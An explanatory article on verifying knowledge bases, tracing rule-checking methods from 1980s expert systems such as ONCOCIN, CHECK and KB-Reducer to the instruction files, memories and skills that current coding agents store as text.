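# Knowledge-base verification for agents with written skills and memories

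## What did expert systems store, and what do agents store now?

Knowledge-base verification means checking a body of stored knowledge for faults such as duplicate, contradictory, circular or missing entries. It developed in the 1980s and 1990s around expert systems, programs that give advice by applying stored if-then rules to the facts of a case. Organisations used them to diagnose faults and diseases, answer help-desk questions and configure products. Agents built on large language models now store procedures, facts and instructions as ordinary text, and these stores develop some of the same faults.

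### A rule and the program that applies it

ONCOCIN was an expert system at the cancer clinic of the Stanford Medical Center. It advised physicians on patients in experimental treatment protocols, which specify the drugs a patient should receive at each visit and the circumstances in which the dose should change. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, an article that first appeared in 1982, print one of its rules in full. Slightly reworded, it runs:

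```
Rule 75: finds the current attenuated (reduced) dose
context:  any drug in MOPP, or any drug in PAVE
if:       this is the start of the first cycle after an aborted one, and
          the blood counts give no reason to reduce the dose
then:     current attenuated dose = 75% of the previous dose
```

MOPP and PAVE are combinations of chemotherapy drugs. The context restricts the rule to drugs in those two combinations. The "if" part lists facts about the patient's treatment, and the "then" part gives a value to one quantity. ONCOCIN stored each rule in the programming language LISP and could also display it in English, so an oncologist could read the rules.

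The if-then rules make up the rule base, which forms the knowledge base together with its declarations of inputs, outputs and constraints. A separate program, the inference engine, selects the rules that apply and draws their conclusions. When ONCOCIN needs a drug's current attenuated dose, the engine collects the rules that set this quantity and fit the drug. It first tries "initial" rules, which give a value by definition, then normal rules such as Rule 75, and finally default rules, which supply the usual value. It stops once a rule succeeds.

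An expert system can therefore give bad advice because its engine misapplies the rules or because the rules themselves are wrong. Suwa and colleagues concentrated on the rules and describe several sources of error. The expert's own knowledge may be incomplete or partly wrong. The knowledge engineer, who turns that knowledge into rules, may know little medicine and misunderstand the expert, and neither of them may notice until the system gives poor advice. Typing mistakes were also frequent.

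### Verification, validation and anomalies

Preece's *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering* borrows software engineer Barry Boehm's descriptions of verification as "building the system right" and validation as "building the right system". For a knowledge base, verification means checking that it is well formed by stated criteria, such as consistency. Validation means checking that the system does what its users need in the real domain.

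Rule 75 shows the difference between verification and validation. Suppose ONCOCIN held another normal rule with the same context and conditions, but with the dose set at 50 percent instead of 75. A program could find the conflict by comparing the text of the two rules, without any information about cancer. Checking whether 75 percent is the right figure is validation, and it requires the treatment protocol, an oncologist or patient records. Preece calls verification essentially objective, while validation is partly subjective because someone has to compare a formal statement with what an expert meant. A system that fails verification is unlikely to be the right system, though it may still give bad advice if it passes.

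A verifier's findings need interpretation because an anomaly, a pattern in a knowledge base that suggests an error, may be harmless. For example, two rules may succeed in the same situation and draw the same conclusion. In ONCOCIN, the duplicate doesn't change the result because the engine stops after the first success, though the rules may become inconsistent if someone later revises one and forgets the other. In an expert system that adds up weighted evidence for a diagnosis, the same two rules cause an error immediately because the program counts one piece of evidence twice. Suwa and colleagues concluded that a checking program should display potential errors and let an expert decide which ones are real.

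### What an agent keeps between sessions

An agent today is a large language model that works in a loop. It reads a request, calls a tool (to open a file or run a command, for example), reads the result and continues. The model can use only what it learned in training and what is in its context, the text it has been given at that moment. Anthropic explains that its coding agent, Claude Code, starts each session with a fresh context, so anything needed in later sessions must be saved in a file. Agents use three kinds of store for this: instruction files, memories and skills.

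An instruction file is a text file that the agent reads at the start of each session. Claude Code looks for files called CLAUDE.md. Many other coding agents use AGENTS.md, which its website describes as a README for agents. More than 60,000 open-source projects have adopted the format. The website's sample file lists commands for installing, starting and testing a project, then a few style rules, such as using single quotes and no semicolons. OpenAI (2025) contributed the format to a foundation under the Linux Foundation.

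People write these files and share them with the code, although Claude Code can also draft one by examining a project. At launch, it loads the CLAUDE.md files from the working directory and every directory above it, joining them end to end without letting any file override another. By default, it reads AGENTS.md only when it finds no project CLAUDE.md. It loads files in subdirectories later, when it starts working there. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, points out that such a file has no schema, or fixed format that a program could check it against, and no built-in confirmation that the agent has followed it. The agent may therefore miss an instruction without anyone noticing.

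A memory is a fact, preference or lesson that an agent writes in one session and reads in later ones. Claude Code saves notes on the user's role and preferences, corrections the user has made, deadlines and decisions not recorded in the code, and where to find outside information. Each note has its own file, and an index called MEMORY.md lists them. At the start of a session, Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index into the context, whichever is smaller. The model opens individual notes when it needs them.

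OpenAI's coding agent Codex can turn past conversations into memory files. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, a background process waits until a conversation has been idle for a while and then saves its useful parts. OpenAI advises teams to keep binding rules in AGENTS.md and to treat memories as an aid to recall. As of May 2026, users had to switch the feature on.

### How a skill reaches the model

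A skill is a stored procedure that an agent can load. The word is still unsettled in research: Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, counts six different things that papers call skills, from program functions to small adjustments of a model's weights. In current coding agents it usually means a folder with a file called SKILL.md and, optionally, scripts and reference documents. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) presented the idea, and in December 2025 the company published the format as an open standard. The following example is a shortened version of one in Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*:

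```
---
description: Summarizes uncommitted changes and flags risks. Use when
  the user asks what changed or wants a commit message.
---
Summarize the changes in a few bullet points. Then list the risks,
such as missing error handling. If nothing has changed, say so.
```

The lines between the dashes describe the skill, and the text below them is its body. Claude Code first puts the name and description of each available skill in the model's context. It cuts the description and an optional field on when to use the skill to a combined 1,536 characters. If a description seems to fit the user's request, the model invokes that skill. Claude Code loads the body only after the skill is invoked. A user can also invoke a skill directly by typing its name, and an author can let only users invoke a skill, which suits procedures with consequences, such as putting software into production.

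Once loaded, the skill's body stays in the conversation for the rest of the session, and Claude Code does not read the file again on later turns. Reference documents in the folder enter the conversation only when the model opens them. When the context fills up, Claude Code summarises the conversation and re-attaches the skills in use, but it keeps only the first 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each skill and 25,000 across all of them. It starts with the most recently invoked skill, so older ones can drop out entirely.

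The description works like the context and the "if" part of Rule 75, and the body works like the "then" part. But ONCOCIN's engine determined whether a condition was true, whereas a language model judges whether a description suits a request. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *One Skill Too Many* that a choice between two similar skills is based on a few hundred characters for each, while the actual requirements are usually in the bodies. If a body forbids an action and the description does not mention it, the prohibition does not affect the choice.

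### Who writes the skills

Skills have more kinds of authors than either of the other stores. A team can commit skills to its project, where everyone who works on it receives them. A developer can keep personal skills that load in all of their projects. Plugins add several skills at once, and some projects copy whole public collections. Yan and colleagues cite one research collection of 138,133 SKILL.md files from 20,556 code repositories and another of 42,447 skills from two marketplaces. Hermes Agent, an agent from Nous Research, can search several skill marketplaces and install a skill with one command, after a scan for attacks such as data theft and hidden instructions.

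Agents also write skills themselves. Two systems from 2023 began this line of work. Voyager, an agent that played the game Minecraft, built a library of code for things it had learned to do, and LATM had language models write small Python tools for later reuse. Of the 124 papers in Li's survey, which runs to the end of May 2026, two date from 2023, 19 from 2025 and 103 from 2026. The newer systems more often store prose. EvolveR (2025) records strategic principles in natural language, Trace2Skill (2026) produces SKILL.md files, and SkillClaw (2026) revises a shared set of skills using many users' sessions. *SkillComposer* (2026) describes two more systems: SkillX, which distils records of an agent's past work into a hierarchy of skills, and SkillRL, in which the skill library and the model's behaviour develop together during training.

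Commercial tools do the same on a smaller scale. When Claude Code has to work out how to build and start an application to verify a change, it can record the working steps as a skill for later sessions and other agents. Hermes Agent goes further. Nous Research's *Skills System* lists when the agent should save a procedure: after working out a workflow of several steps, finding a way past errors, or being corrected by the user. The agent can create, change and delete skills without human approval unless the user turns on the option to review each change.

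The benefit of self-written skills is uncertain. Yan and colleagues cite a benchmark in which curated skills raised the average pass rate on tasks from 33.9% to 50.5%, but *SkillComposer* cites benchmark evidence that skills an agent writes for itself may bring no average gain. An agent can store even a bad procedure in seconds, and the procedure stays until something removes it.

### Readable, but too much to read

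A rule base and an agent's files have an advantage over the weights of a neural network, because a person can open them, read an entry and correct it. Both also grow one entry at a time, with many contributors. Oncologists and knowledge engineers assembled ONCOCIN's rules together. A coding agent may work with its team's skills, a developer's personal ones, a marketplace's plugins and its own notes, and whoever adds the next entry may not have seen the rest. Nous Research's *Curator*, which documents the maintenance routine of Hermes Agent, says that the authorship of some older skills cannot be recovered. It adds that without maintenance the agent's own skills pile up into dozens of "narrow near-duplicates". Overlap is also common in human-made collections, where Yan and colleagues estimate that nearly one in four installed skills sits beside another that does the same job.

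Developers of expert systems usually checked a knowledge base by reading it carefully. Preece cites a survey of business-system developers in which this kind of proofreading, called inspection, was the most common check, though Preece considers it arguably the least reliable. A contradiction between two entries is easy to miss when they are far apart and each looks sensible by itself. Trial runs help, but Suwa and colleagues observed that even hundreds of test cases can rarely guarantee a knowledge base free of errors. For the expert system ONCOCIN, they wrote a program that searched the rules systematically while the rule base was still being built. Anthropic now advises Claude Code users, much as a knowledge engineer would have, to review their instruction files periodically for outdated or conflicting entries, and it offers a command that has the model do the reading.

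## Which faults did the first checkers look for, and how did they find them?

A program can search a rule base for a fault only if someone has defined that fault as a pattern in the rules. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) defined redundancy, subsumption, conflict and missing rules in this way, and described the program that used these definitions to check the medical expert system ONCOCIN. According to Preece's *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, this program was probably the first verification tool for a knowledge base. The definitions contain nothing about medicine, so the same checks could work on rules about taxes or computer orders.

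### Five faults

Ten years later, Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, restated the definitions in formal logic and added circularity to the list of faults. In simplified form, each rule has a set of conditions, C, and one conclusion, d, and succeeds when all its conditions hold. Many of their examples concern people at a university.

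An entry is redundant if removing it changes no result, whatever facts the user enters. The plainest case is a duplicate:

```
if a person is a university member and is enrolled, then the person is a student
if a person is enrolled and is a university member, then the person is a student
```

Two rules are duplicates when C₁ = C₂ and d₁ = d₂. The order of the conditions makes no difference.

Subsumption is redundancy between a narrow rule and a broad one:

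```
if a person is a professor and has tenure, then the person is faculty
if a person is a professor, then the person is faculty
```

One rule subsumes another when it has the same conclusion and its conditions are a subset of the other's. In this pair d₁ = d₂ and C₂ ⊂ C₁, so the second rule subsumes the first. The direction is easy to get wrong because the rule with fewer conditions covers more situations. Every tenured professor is a professor, so the first rule is redundant.

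Deleting the narrow rule may still be the wrong repair because, as Preece and colleagues point out, redundancy can be a symptom of missing knowledge. Perhaps whoever wrote the broad rule meant "a professor and employed full-time" and left out the last part. If that condition is added, neither rule is redundant.

Two rules conflict when their conditions can hold together but their conclusions cannot. Preece gives this example:

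```
if a person is a teaching assistant, then the person is staff
if a person is a teaching assistant and is enrolled, then the person is a student
```

A program can find this conflict only if it also has a semantic constraint, a declaration that certain statements cannot hold together, because the words "staff" and "student" don't themselves rule out a person being both. Domain experts have to supply these declarations and can get them wrong. A university might well count an enrolled teaching assistant as both staff and student, in which case the error is in the constraint, not the rules. ONCOCIN's checker could find conflicts without such declarations because each quantity in ONCOCIN has only one value at a time. Two different doses of the same drug for the same patient are therefore incompatible, whatever the drug is.

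Circularity means that a conclusion depends on itself:

```
if a person has a degree, then the person is a graduate
if a person is a graduate, then the person has a degree
```

Two rules form a loop when each rule's conclusion is among the other's conditions, so that d₁ is in C₂ and d₂ is in C₁. In a longer loop, each rule's conclusion is among the conditions of the next rule, and the last conclusion is among the conditions of the first. Both statements about graduates are true, and Preece and colleagues note that many knowledge bases contain such pairs. The inference engine only has to detect the loop. But the pair is useful only if the user can enter either fact directly. If the user can enter neither, and no other rule supplies one, neither rule can ever succeed.

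The last fault is a gap:

```
if the size is small, then the cost is low
if the size is large, then the cost is high
```

A rule base has a gap when some legitimate combination of facts leads to no conclusion. For example, if an item's size can be medium but the two rules for size cover only other values, no rule applies to a medium-sized item. A checker can't find this gap by comparing the two rules with each other. It also needs a description of the situations the rules should cover, such as a list of permitted sizes.

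### From rules to a table

The regular form of ONCOCIN's rules made them easy for a program to analyse. Each function that could appear in a condition had a template giving the role of each argument and a short description of the function's meaning. For example, the function `$IS` takes a parameter (a named quantity, such as the cycle number) and a value, and succeeds when the parameter has that value. The checker could use this information to work out when a rule would succeed, without patient data or a working inference engine.

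The checker first grouped the rules that give a value to the same parameter in the same context, such as the dose of one drug in one combination of drugs. Rules for different parameters cannot give competing values, so the checker could examine each group separately.

For each set, it then collected every parameter in the conditions and made a table of all combinations of their values. It entered beside each combination the rules that would succeed and the values they would give. The faults could then be read almost directly from the table. Two ordinary rules in the same row conflict if they give different values and are redundant if they give the same value. If two rules are alike except that one has extra conditions, one subsumes the other. An empty row suggests a missing rule.

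### The dose of Cytoxan

Suwa and colleagues demonstrate the method on seven rules that determine the current attenuated dose of Cytoxan, a drug used in CVP chemotherapy. In their example, a developer has just added one rule and deleted another, and wants to know whether the change has caused errors. The checker could examine the whole rule base or only the rules that a change affected, as it did here.

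The seven rules use three parameters: whether the blood counts are good enough to avoid a dose reduction, the number of the current treatment cycle, and the number of cycles since significant radiation. The first is yes or no. The other two are whole numbers, but 1 is the only number that appears in the rules, so the program only had to distinguish "1" from "other" for each. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Doses are in milligrams per square metre of body surface (mg/m²).

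| Combination | Blood counts good | Cycle | Cycles since radiation | Rules that can succeed, and their doses | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | yes | 1 | 1 | 80: 250 mg/m²; 76 (default): previous dose plus 50 mg/m² | |
| C2 | no | 1 | 1 | 667 and 67: both 250 mg/m², reduced for the blood counts | redundancy |
| C3 | yes | 1 | other | 76 (default): previous dose plus 50 mg/m² | |
| C4 | no | 1 | other | none | gap |
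| C5 | yes | other | 1 | 82: 250 mg/m² or the previous dose, whichever is lower; 76 (default): previous dose plus 50 mg/m² | |
| C6 | no | other | 1 | 600: 250 mg/m² or the previous dose, whichever is lower; 69: the same, reduced for the blood counts | conflict |
| C7 | yes | other | other | 76 (default): previous dose plus 50 mg/m² | |
| C8 | no | other | other | none | gap |

In C2, rules 667 and 67 succeed for the same patients and give the same dose, so one of them is redundant. In C6, rules 600 and 69 succeed for the same patients but give different doses, so they conflict. The program cannot determine which dose is right. A reader might suspect rule 600, because it gives patients with poor blood counts the same dose that rule 82 gives patients with good ones.

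C1 also has two rules with different doses, but they don't conflict, because Rule 76 is a default rule and ONCOCIN tries default rules last. The engine stops at Rule 80 in C1, and at Rule 82 in C5, before reaching Rule 76. Rule 76 depends only on the blood counts, so it could succeed in all four rows where they are good, but it sets the dose only in C3 and C7.

The checker therefore used the order in which the engine tries the rules, which is not in their conditions or conclusions. If another engine tried the rules in numerical order, Rule 76 would come before Rule 80, and a patient in C1 would receive a different dose even though nobody had changed either rule.

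No rule covers C4 or C8. Both rows describe patients with poor blood counts who are not in the first cycle after radiation, and they differ only in the cycle number. A single rule that ignored the cycle number could cover both. The checker treated the rows separately and could draft a rule for each. Its draft for C4 contains all three conditions and ends "Conclude that the current attenuated dose is ...". If the rule seemed appropriate, the expert supplied the dose and the developer added the rule.

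A default can also hide a gap. In a second example, two rules reduce the dose of the drug DTIC when a patient's white blood cell count is low. One sets the dose to 25 percent for counts from 1,500 up to 2,000, and the other appears to set it to 50 percent for counts from 2,000 up to 3,000. The default is 100 percent, and the checker reported no problems. Read literally, the table also applies the default to counts below 1,500, so patients with the lowest counts would get a full dose. ONCOCIN may have handled these patients elsewhere, perhaps by postponing treatment. A check for empty rows cannot show whether they were overlooked, because the default has already filled those rows.

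### How the tables grow

Comparing rules in pairs takes little computation. A set of n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 21 for the Cytoxan rules and 124,750 for a set of 500. Looking for gaps takes much more, because the number of rows is the product of the number of values each parameter can take. Ten yes-or-no parameters give 1,024 rows, and twenty give more than a million.

ONCOCIN's tables stayed small because its developers had already divided the rules by drug and treatment. Preece and colleagues doubted that other rule bases would divide so well. In two of their own, with about 150 and 500 rules, more than 90 percent of the rules set the same parameter, so nearly all of them would have ended up in one table.

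The method also requires every value to be certain. A patient in ONCOCIN belongs to exactly one row because each parameter has one known value. In EMYCIN, a Stanford tool for building expert systems that could handle uncertain facts, a parameter might have several possible values at once. A patient could then match several rows, and rules from different rows could succeed together.

### Findings that are not errors

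Suwa and colleagues considered conflict sure to be an error, but not redundancy or subsumption. An expert may write a subsumed rule on purpose, even in a system that adds up evidence, where a duplicate rule does harm. Suppose one rule adds 0.4 to the score for an infection if the patient has a fever, and another adds a further 0.2 if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck. A checker would report the second rule because it supports the same conclusion under stricter conditions. But the expert may want a patient with both signs to score 0.6, and deleting the second rule would reduce that score to 0.4.

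*Expert system verification and validation* (O'Keefe and O'Leary, 1993) gives another reason for such pairs. Developers may want the engine to try the most specific rule first and fall back on a general one if it doesn't have all the facts. Preece and colleagues think a checker should report these pairs anyway. The arrangement depends on the order in which a particular engine tries rules, and the developers may never have written that assumption down.

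Outside ONCOCIN, even conflicting rules are sometimes intentional. O'Keefe and O'Leary note that some expert-system tools allow them, either to offer several conclusions or to collect evidence for each. A system that ranks possible diseases, for example, needs rules that support different diseases. Conflicts can safely be treated as errors in a system like ONCOCIN, which must settle on one dose, but not in every expert system.

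The search for gaps produces false alarms because some combinations of facts cannot occur. Suwa and colleagues mention pregnant males, who are impossible by definition, and infant alcoholics, who don't exist in practice. A program that checks every combination would report missing rules for both.

A small rule base in Preece and colleagues shows how far constraints help. Its rules classify someone as an undergraduate, a graduate student or a member of staff using three yes-or-no facts: whether the person belongs to the university, is enrolled, and has a bachelor's degree. Of the eight combinations, a constraint that nobody can be enrolled without belonging to the university removes two, and the rules cover three. This leaves three apparent gaps. One is a member of the university who is not enrolled and has no degree, probably because the developers forgot about staff without degrees. The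 other two are people outside the university. Whether they need a status depends on the system's purpose, which the rules do not include.

Suwa and colleagues wanted the checker to prompt the expert to explain why an apparent error was acceptable, then store the answer in a form that later checks could use. The version they described in 1982 did not yet do this, and it still listed impossible combinations. They planned to let experts declare how parameters were related so that the program could leave those combinations out.

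### What the checker found in ONCOCIN

In periodic runs, the checker suggested missing rules that the oncology expert had overlooked. It also found conflicting and redundant rules, most of them because someone had given a rule the wrong context and the program had therefore put it in the wrong table. A misplaced rule can cause two findings, since it may conflict with a rule in the wrong table and leave an empty row in the right one.

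The checker also raised one useful false alarm, when it proposed a rule for a combination of values that made no sense. When the developers discussed why, they realised that several yes-or-no parameters were really different values of a single parameter. For example, three yes-or-no parameters for whether a disease is at stage one, two or three produce eight combinations, of which at most four are possible (one for each stage and one for none). A single "stage" parameter removes the impossible combinations without needing constraints.

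Both the knowledge engineers and the oncologists found the tables much easier to understand than a list of rules, and the tables made the rule base easier to change. The tables may have been as valuable as the automatic checks, since an expert who sees all the doses for one drug side by side can notice a wrong dose that no program would flag. Suwa and colleagues do not report how many faults the checker found, how many of its warnings were false, or whether any of the faults would have affected a patient's treatment.

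### What CHECK added

ONCOCIN's checker examined each table by itself and did not look for circular rules. In *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* (1985), Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues presented CHECK, a program that also examined how rules connect. They developed it at Lockheed for the company's own expert-system shell, a ready-made inference engine to which developers add rules. Like ONCOCIN's checker, CHECK looked for redundant, conflicting, subsumed and missing rules. It also looked for circular rules, unreachable clauses and dead-end clauses.

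A dead end is a condition that can't be satisfied, because the user cannot enter the required value and no rule concludes it. For example, a rule that applies only when the size is "huge" can never succeed if the permitted sizes are small, medium and large. An unreachable conclusion is one that no other rule uses as a condition and that is not among the system's declared final answers. Preece and colleagues give the example of a rule that, because of a typing mistake, concludes that someone is a "PROFESOR". The same misspelling can also cause a dead end, because any rule that requires "PROFESSOR" may now have nothing to satisfy it.

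The word "unreachable" comes from goal-driven engines. Such an engine starts with a question and looks for rules that could answer it, then for rules that could establish the conditions of those rules, and so on. It never reaches a rule whose conclusion nobody needs. A data-driven engine starts with the facts and applies whatever rules it can, so it may apply such a rule. The developers of CHECK did not consider unneeded conclusions a problem in data-driven rules. Preece and colleagues disagreed, because a conclusion that never reaches the user or another rule is useless in either kind of engine.

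CHECK worked by comparing every pair of rules and storing the results in three tables. The "if-if" table compares their conditions and records whether they are the same, different or in conflict, or whether one set contains the other. The "then-then" table compares their conclusions in the same way. The "then-if" table records whether the conclusion of one rule appears among the conditions of another. Preece and colleagues work through six rules:

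```
1  if university member and enrolled,     then student
2  if student and no bachelor's degree,   then undergraduate
3  if student,                            then undergraduate
4  if student and bachelor's degree,      then graduate student
5  if university member and not enrolled, then staff
6  if student,                            then enrolled
```

Rules 2 and 3 have the same conclusion, and the conditions of Rule 2 include those of Rule 3. Rule 3 therefore subsumes Rule 2. Rules 3 and 4 have incompatible conclusions, and any student with a bachelor's degree meets the conditions of both, so Preece and colleagues class them as a conflict. CHECK itself may have missed this pair, because by their account it treated two rules as conflicting only if their conditions were identical.

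These two findings also show why a checker should not make repairs automatically. Deleting Rule 3 removes both faults, because Rules 2 and 4 already divide students correctly into those with a degree and those without. The obvious repair for the first fault, deleting the redundant Rule 2, would leave Rule 3 in conflict with Rule 4.

The "then-if" table provides the links for a dependency chart, which shows how the rules depend on each other and lead to the system's goals. The program finds circular rules by looking for a path through the links that returns to its starting point. For example, Rule 1 concludes that someone is a student, which is the condition of Rule 6, and Rule 6 concludes that the person is enrolled, which is one of the conditions of Rule 1.

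A later article, *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1987), added more faults to CHECK's list. One was an unnecessary condition, such as when two rules draw the same conclusion and differ only in that one requires a fact and the other requires its absence. The article also added illegal values, which are not on the permitted list, and permitted values that no rule mentions, such as "medium" in a rule base with no rule for medium-sized items.

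Looking for unmentioned values takes far less computation than listing every combination, but it finds fewer gaps. Suppose a decision depends on two yes-or-no facts, and the only rules cover "yes, yes" and "no, no". CHECK would find no unmentioned values, because each value appears in some rule, while the table method would show two empty rows.

CHECK's usefulness in practice is hard to judge. Nguyen and colleagues say they had used it to analyse a wide variety of knowledge bases, but Preece and colleagues found no examples from real ones in the published papers. They also noted that, apart from the search for loops, CHECK and ONCOCIN's checker both compared rules two at a time, so they missed any redundancy or conflict that appears only when several rules are chained together.

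## How were faults found that appear only when rules are chained?

The conclusion of one rule is often a condition of another, so two rules can conflict without looking alike. Take four rules for a university library, which lends rare books to some borrowers:

```
1  if staff member (a),      then full privileges (p)
2  if full privileges (p),   then may borrow rare books (x)
3  if unpaid fine (b),       then account suspended (q)
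4  if account suspended (q), then may not borrow rare books (not x)
```

The librarian enters only a and b, and the rules derive the rest. Under these rules, a staff member with an unpaid fine both may and may not borrow rare books. CHECK would probably miss this conflict because rules 2 and 4 share no condition.

A looser check could report any two rules with incompatible conclusions, unless their conditions contradict each other. It would report rules 2 and 4, but this would be a false alarm in a library that never fines its staff. Rules 2 and 4 are worded the same whether or not a library fines its staff. The libraries differ in which inputs can occur together, and those inputs appear only in rules 1 and 3.

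Comparing rules without following the chains also produces false gaps. Preece and colleagues give this example:

```
if L,     then M
if not L, then N
if N,     then M
```

A table for M has columns for L and N. The row in which neither holds is empty, so ONCOCIN's checker would suggest a missing rule. But that case can never occur, because N holds whenever L does not.

### Environments and labels

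To avoid these mistakes, a checker has to trace each conclusion back to the facts a user can enter. An environment is a set of inputs that breaks no semantic constraint. Checking the rules against a single environment is not enough. *Approximate declarative semantics for rule base anomalies* (Zhang and Luqi, 1999) describes a small rule base that is consistent with two facts but contradicts itself when a third is added. The paper concludes that consistency has to hold for every legitimate set of facts. The library's rules likewise show no fault until someone enters both a and b.

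There are usually too many combinations of inputs to test one by one. A conclusion's label records which combinations lead to it by listing only the minimal environments, the sets of inputs from which nothing can be removed without losing the conclusion. If x follows from {a}, it also follows from {a, b}, so the label needs only {a}. This works only if a new fact never cancels an earlier conclusion.

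*Knowledge-Base Reduction* (Ginsberg, 1988) used labels to check rule bases. Ginsberg took the idea from a truth maintenance system, a program that records the assumptions behind each conclusion. His program, KB-Reducer, came from AT&T Bell Laboratories. For rules without variables, the method can in principle find every conflict and redundancy, however long the chains are.

### How KB-Reducer works

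KB-Reducer first sorts the rules into levels. A rule is at level 0 if all its conditions are inputs. Any other rule is one level above the highest rule it depends on. In the library, rules 1 and 3 are at level 0, and rules 2 and 4 are at level 1. Rules that form a loop have no level, so the program detects loops at this stage. It cannot continue until someone removes them.

It then processes each rule once, starting at level 0. It combines the labels of the rule's conditions, drops any combination that breaks a semantic constraint or contains a smaller one, and adds what remains to the label of the rule's conclusion. If one condition follows from {a} or {b} and the other from {c}, for example, the rule's own label is {a, c} or {b, c}. The library's rules have one condition each, so the labels simply pass along the chain:

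```
rule 1:  label of p      =  {a}
rule 3:  label of q      =  {b}
rule 2:  label of x      =  {a}
rule 4:  label of not x  =  {b}
```

After processing each rule, KB-Reducer compares the label of the rule's conclusion with the labels of any incompatible conclusions. Here it compares {a} with {b}. Neither contains the other, so it checks their union, {a, b}, and reports a potential contradiction if the union is admissible. If the developers have declared that staff members never have unpaid fines, the union is not admissible and the program reports nothing.

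When one environment contains the other, KB-Reducer reports a definite contradiction. Suppose another rule bars staff on probation from borrowing rare books. The label of "not x" then also includes {a, c}, where c means "on probation". Since {a, c} contains {a}, every staff member on probation gets both answers. Williamson and Dahl (1993), in *Knowledge Base Reduction for Verifying Rule Bases Containing Equations*, describe a later version for Boeing that also handled arithmetic. They kept the two tests separate, even though the union test finds everything the subset test does, because conflicts from the subset test tended to be the most troublesome.

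Labels also reveal rules that can never apply. Suppose the library adds a rule that refers anyone with full privileges and a suspended account to the head librarian. Its conditions, p and q, combine to {a, b}. If staff members never have unpaid fines, there is no admissible environment in which the rule applies, although each condition can hold separately.

### A redundant rule that no other rule subsumes

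Now add a fifth rule to the library:

```
5  if staff member (a), then may borrow rare books (x)
```

Rule 5 is redundant because rules 1 and 2 together already lead from a to x. No single rule subsumes rule 5, because only rule 2 has the same conclusion, and its condition is p, not a.

KB-Reducer finds redundant rules after it has completed all the labels. It looks for rules that are the only source of some environment in a label, and treats the rest as redundant. Rule 1 is the only source of {a} in the label of p, so it stays. Rules 2 and 5 both supply {a} to the label of x, so the program reports both. The developers can delete either one, but not both. According to Preece, Ginsberg's original redundancy check was incorrect because its results depended on the order in which the program computed the labels. In *Checking Quasi-First-Order-Logic Rule-Based Systems for Inconsistency and Redundancy*,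 Ginsberg and Williamson corrected the procedure and extended the method to rules with variables.

EVA, Lockheed's successor to CHECK, tested each rule for redundancy by setting it aside, assuming its conditions and trying to derive its conclusion from the other rules. For rule 5, it would assume a, derive p by rule 1 and x by rule 2, and report the rule as redundant. For rule 2, it would assume p and get no further, because no rule leads from p back to a. EVA would therefore report only rule 5, whereas KB-Reducer reports both rules because a borrower can have p only through a. EVA could also follow a chain through two terms that the developers had declared synonyms.

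Preece and colleagues point out that developers may add such a shortcut to make the system faster. It becomes dangerous when someone changes the rules. If the library later edits rule 2 to restrict rare books to professors, rule 5 will still admit all staff.

KB-Reducer assumes that every rule whose conditions hold will apply, so it would report a false contradiction between Rule 80 and the default Rule 76 if given ONCOCIN's Cytoxan rules.

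### General definitions

Preece and Shinghal (1994), in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, define the faults without referring to pairs of rules. In slightly simplified notation, R is the rule base, E is an environment, and Con(R, E) is the set of conclusions that follow from R and E. A goal is a conclusion the system is meant to give its user.

| Fault | In words | In symbols |
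|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Removing rule r changes no conclusion in any environment | Con(R, E) = Con(R − {r}, E) for every E |
| Conflict | In some environment, the rules lead to every statement in a semantic constraint C | C ⊆ Con(R, E) for some E and some C |
| Circularity | In some environment, a rule can apply only if its own conclusion H is supplied as an input | for some E, r cannot apply given E but can apply given E ∪ {H} |
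| Gap | In some environment, the rules lead to no goal | Con(R, E) contains no goal, for some E |

For the library, C is {x, not x} and E is {a, b}. Duplicates, subsumed rules and conflicting pairs are special cases in which the chains are one rule long. The library's rules also have a gap under the last definition. A student without a fine gets no answer about rare books, because no rule applies to someone who is neither a staff member nor in debt to the library.

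### Three levels of check

Preece and colleagues developed COVER, a checker that let its user choose how deeply to search. Its three levels of check required very different amounts of computation.

Integrity checks test how each rule connects to the rest of the knowledge base. Like CHECK, they find dead ends and unused conclusions, but they also find declared inputs that appear in no rule. COVER looks up each condition and conclusion in stored tables of inputs, goals and conclusions, so the work is roughly proportional to the number of rules.

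Rule checks compare rules in pairs, as the earlier checkers did, so doubling the number of rules should roughly quadruple the work. In practice, COVER's work grew more slowly because it compared the conditions of two rules only if their conclusions were the same or incompatible.

Extension checks follow every possible chain of rules to find the general forms of redundancy and conflict, as well as missing rules. Preece and Shinghal estimate the number of paths as b^d, where the breadth b is the average number of conditions in a rule and the depth d is the average number of rules in a chain. With three conditions per rule, chains of two rules give 3² = 9 paths, and chains of ten give 3¹⁰ = 59,049. COVER then has to compare the resulting environments with each other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of environments.

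Developers could run the integrity checks whenever they added a few rules. The extension checks often took hours, so Preece and colleagues expected developers to run them only after major changes. Running the integrity checks first also made the later reports easier to read. If two rules conflict directly and five chains lead to their shared condition, an extension check reports the same mistake repeatedly.

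### Why the full check was often feasible

Following every chain is infeasible in the worst case. Each yes-or-no input can appear in an environment as true, as false or not at all, so n inputs allow 3ⁿ environments. Ginsberg's largest reported example, a rheumatology rule base with 84 inputs, allows about 10⁴⁰, but KB-Reducer needed only 34,522. *Theory Revision via Prior Operationalization* (Ginsberg, 1988) reports about ten hours of computing time for this rule base, which had 367 rules in four levels. Rule bases of about 50 and 150 rules took 40 seconds and five minutes.

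Preece and Shinghal found something similar when they ran COVER on five real systems. The computation needed for the extension check never approached the worst case, mainly because the chains were short, and it did not correlate with the number of rules. They suspected that short chains were common in practice, but they based this on experience and anecdote and did not consider the five systems a representative sample.

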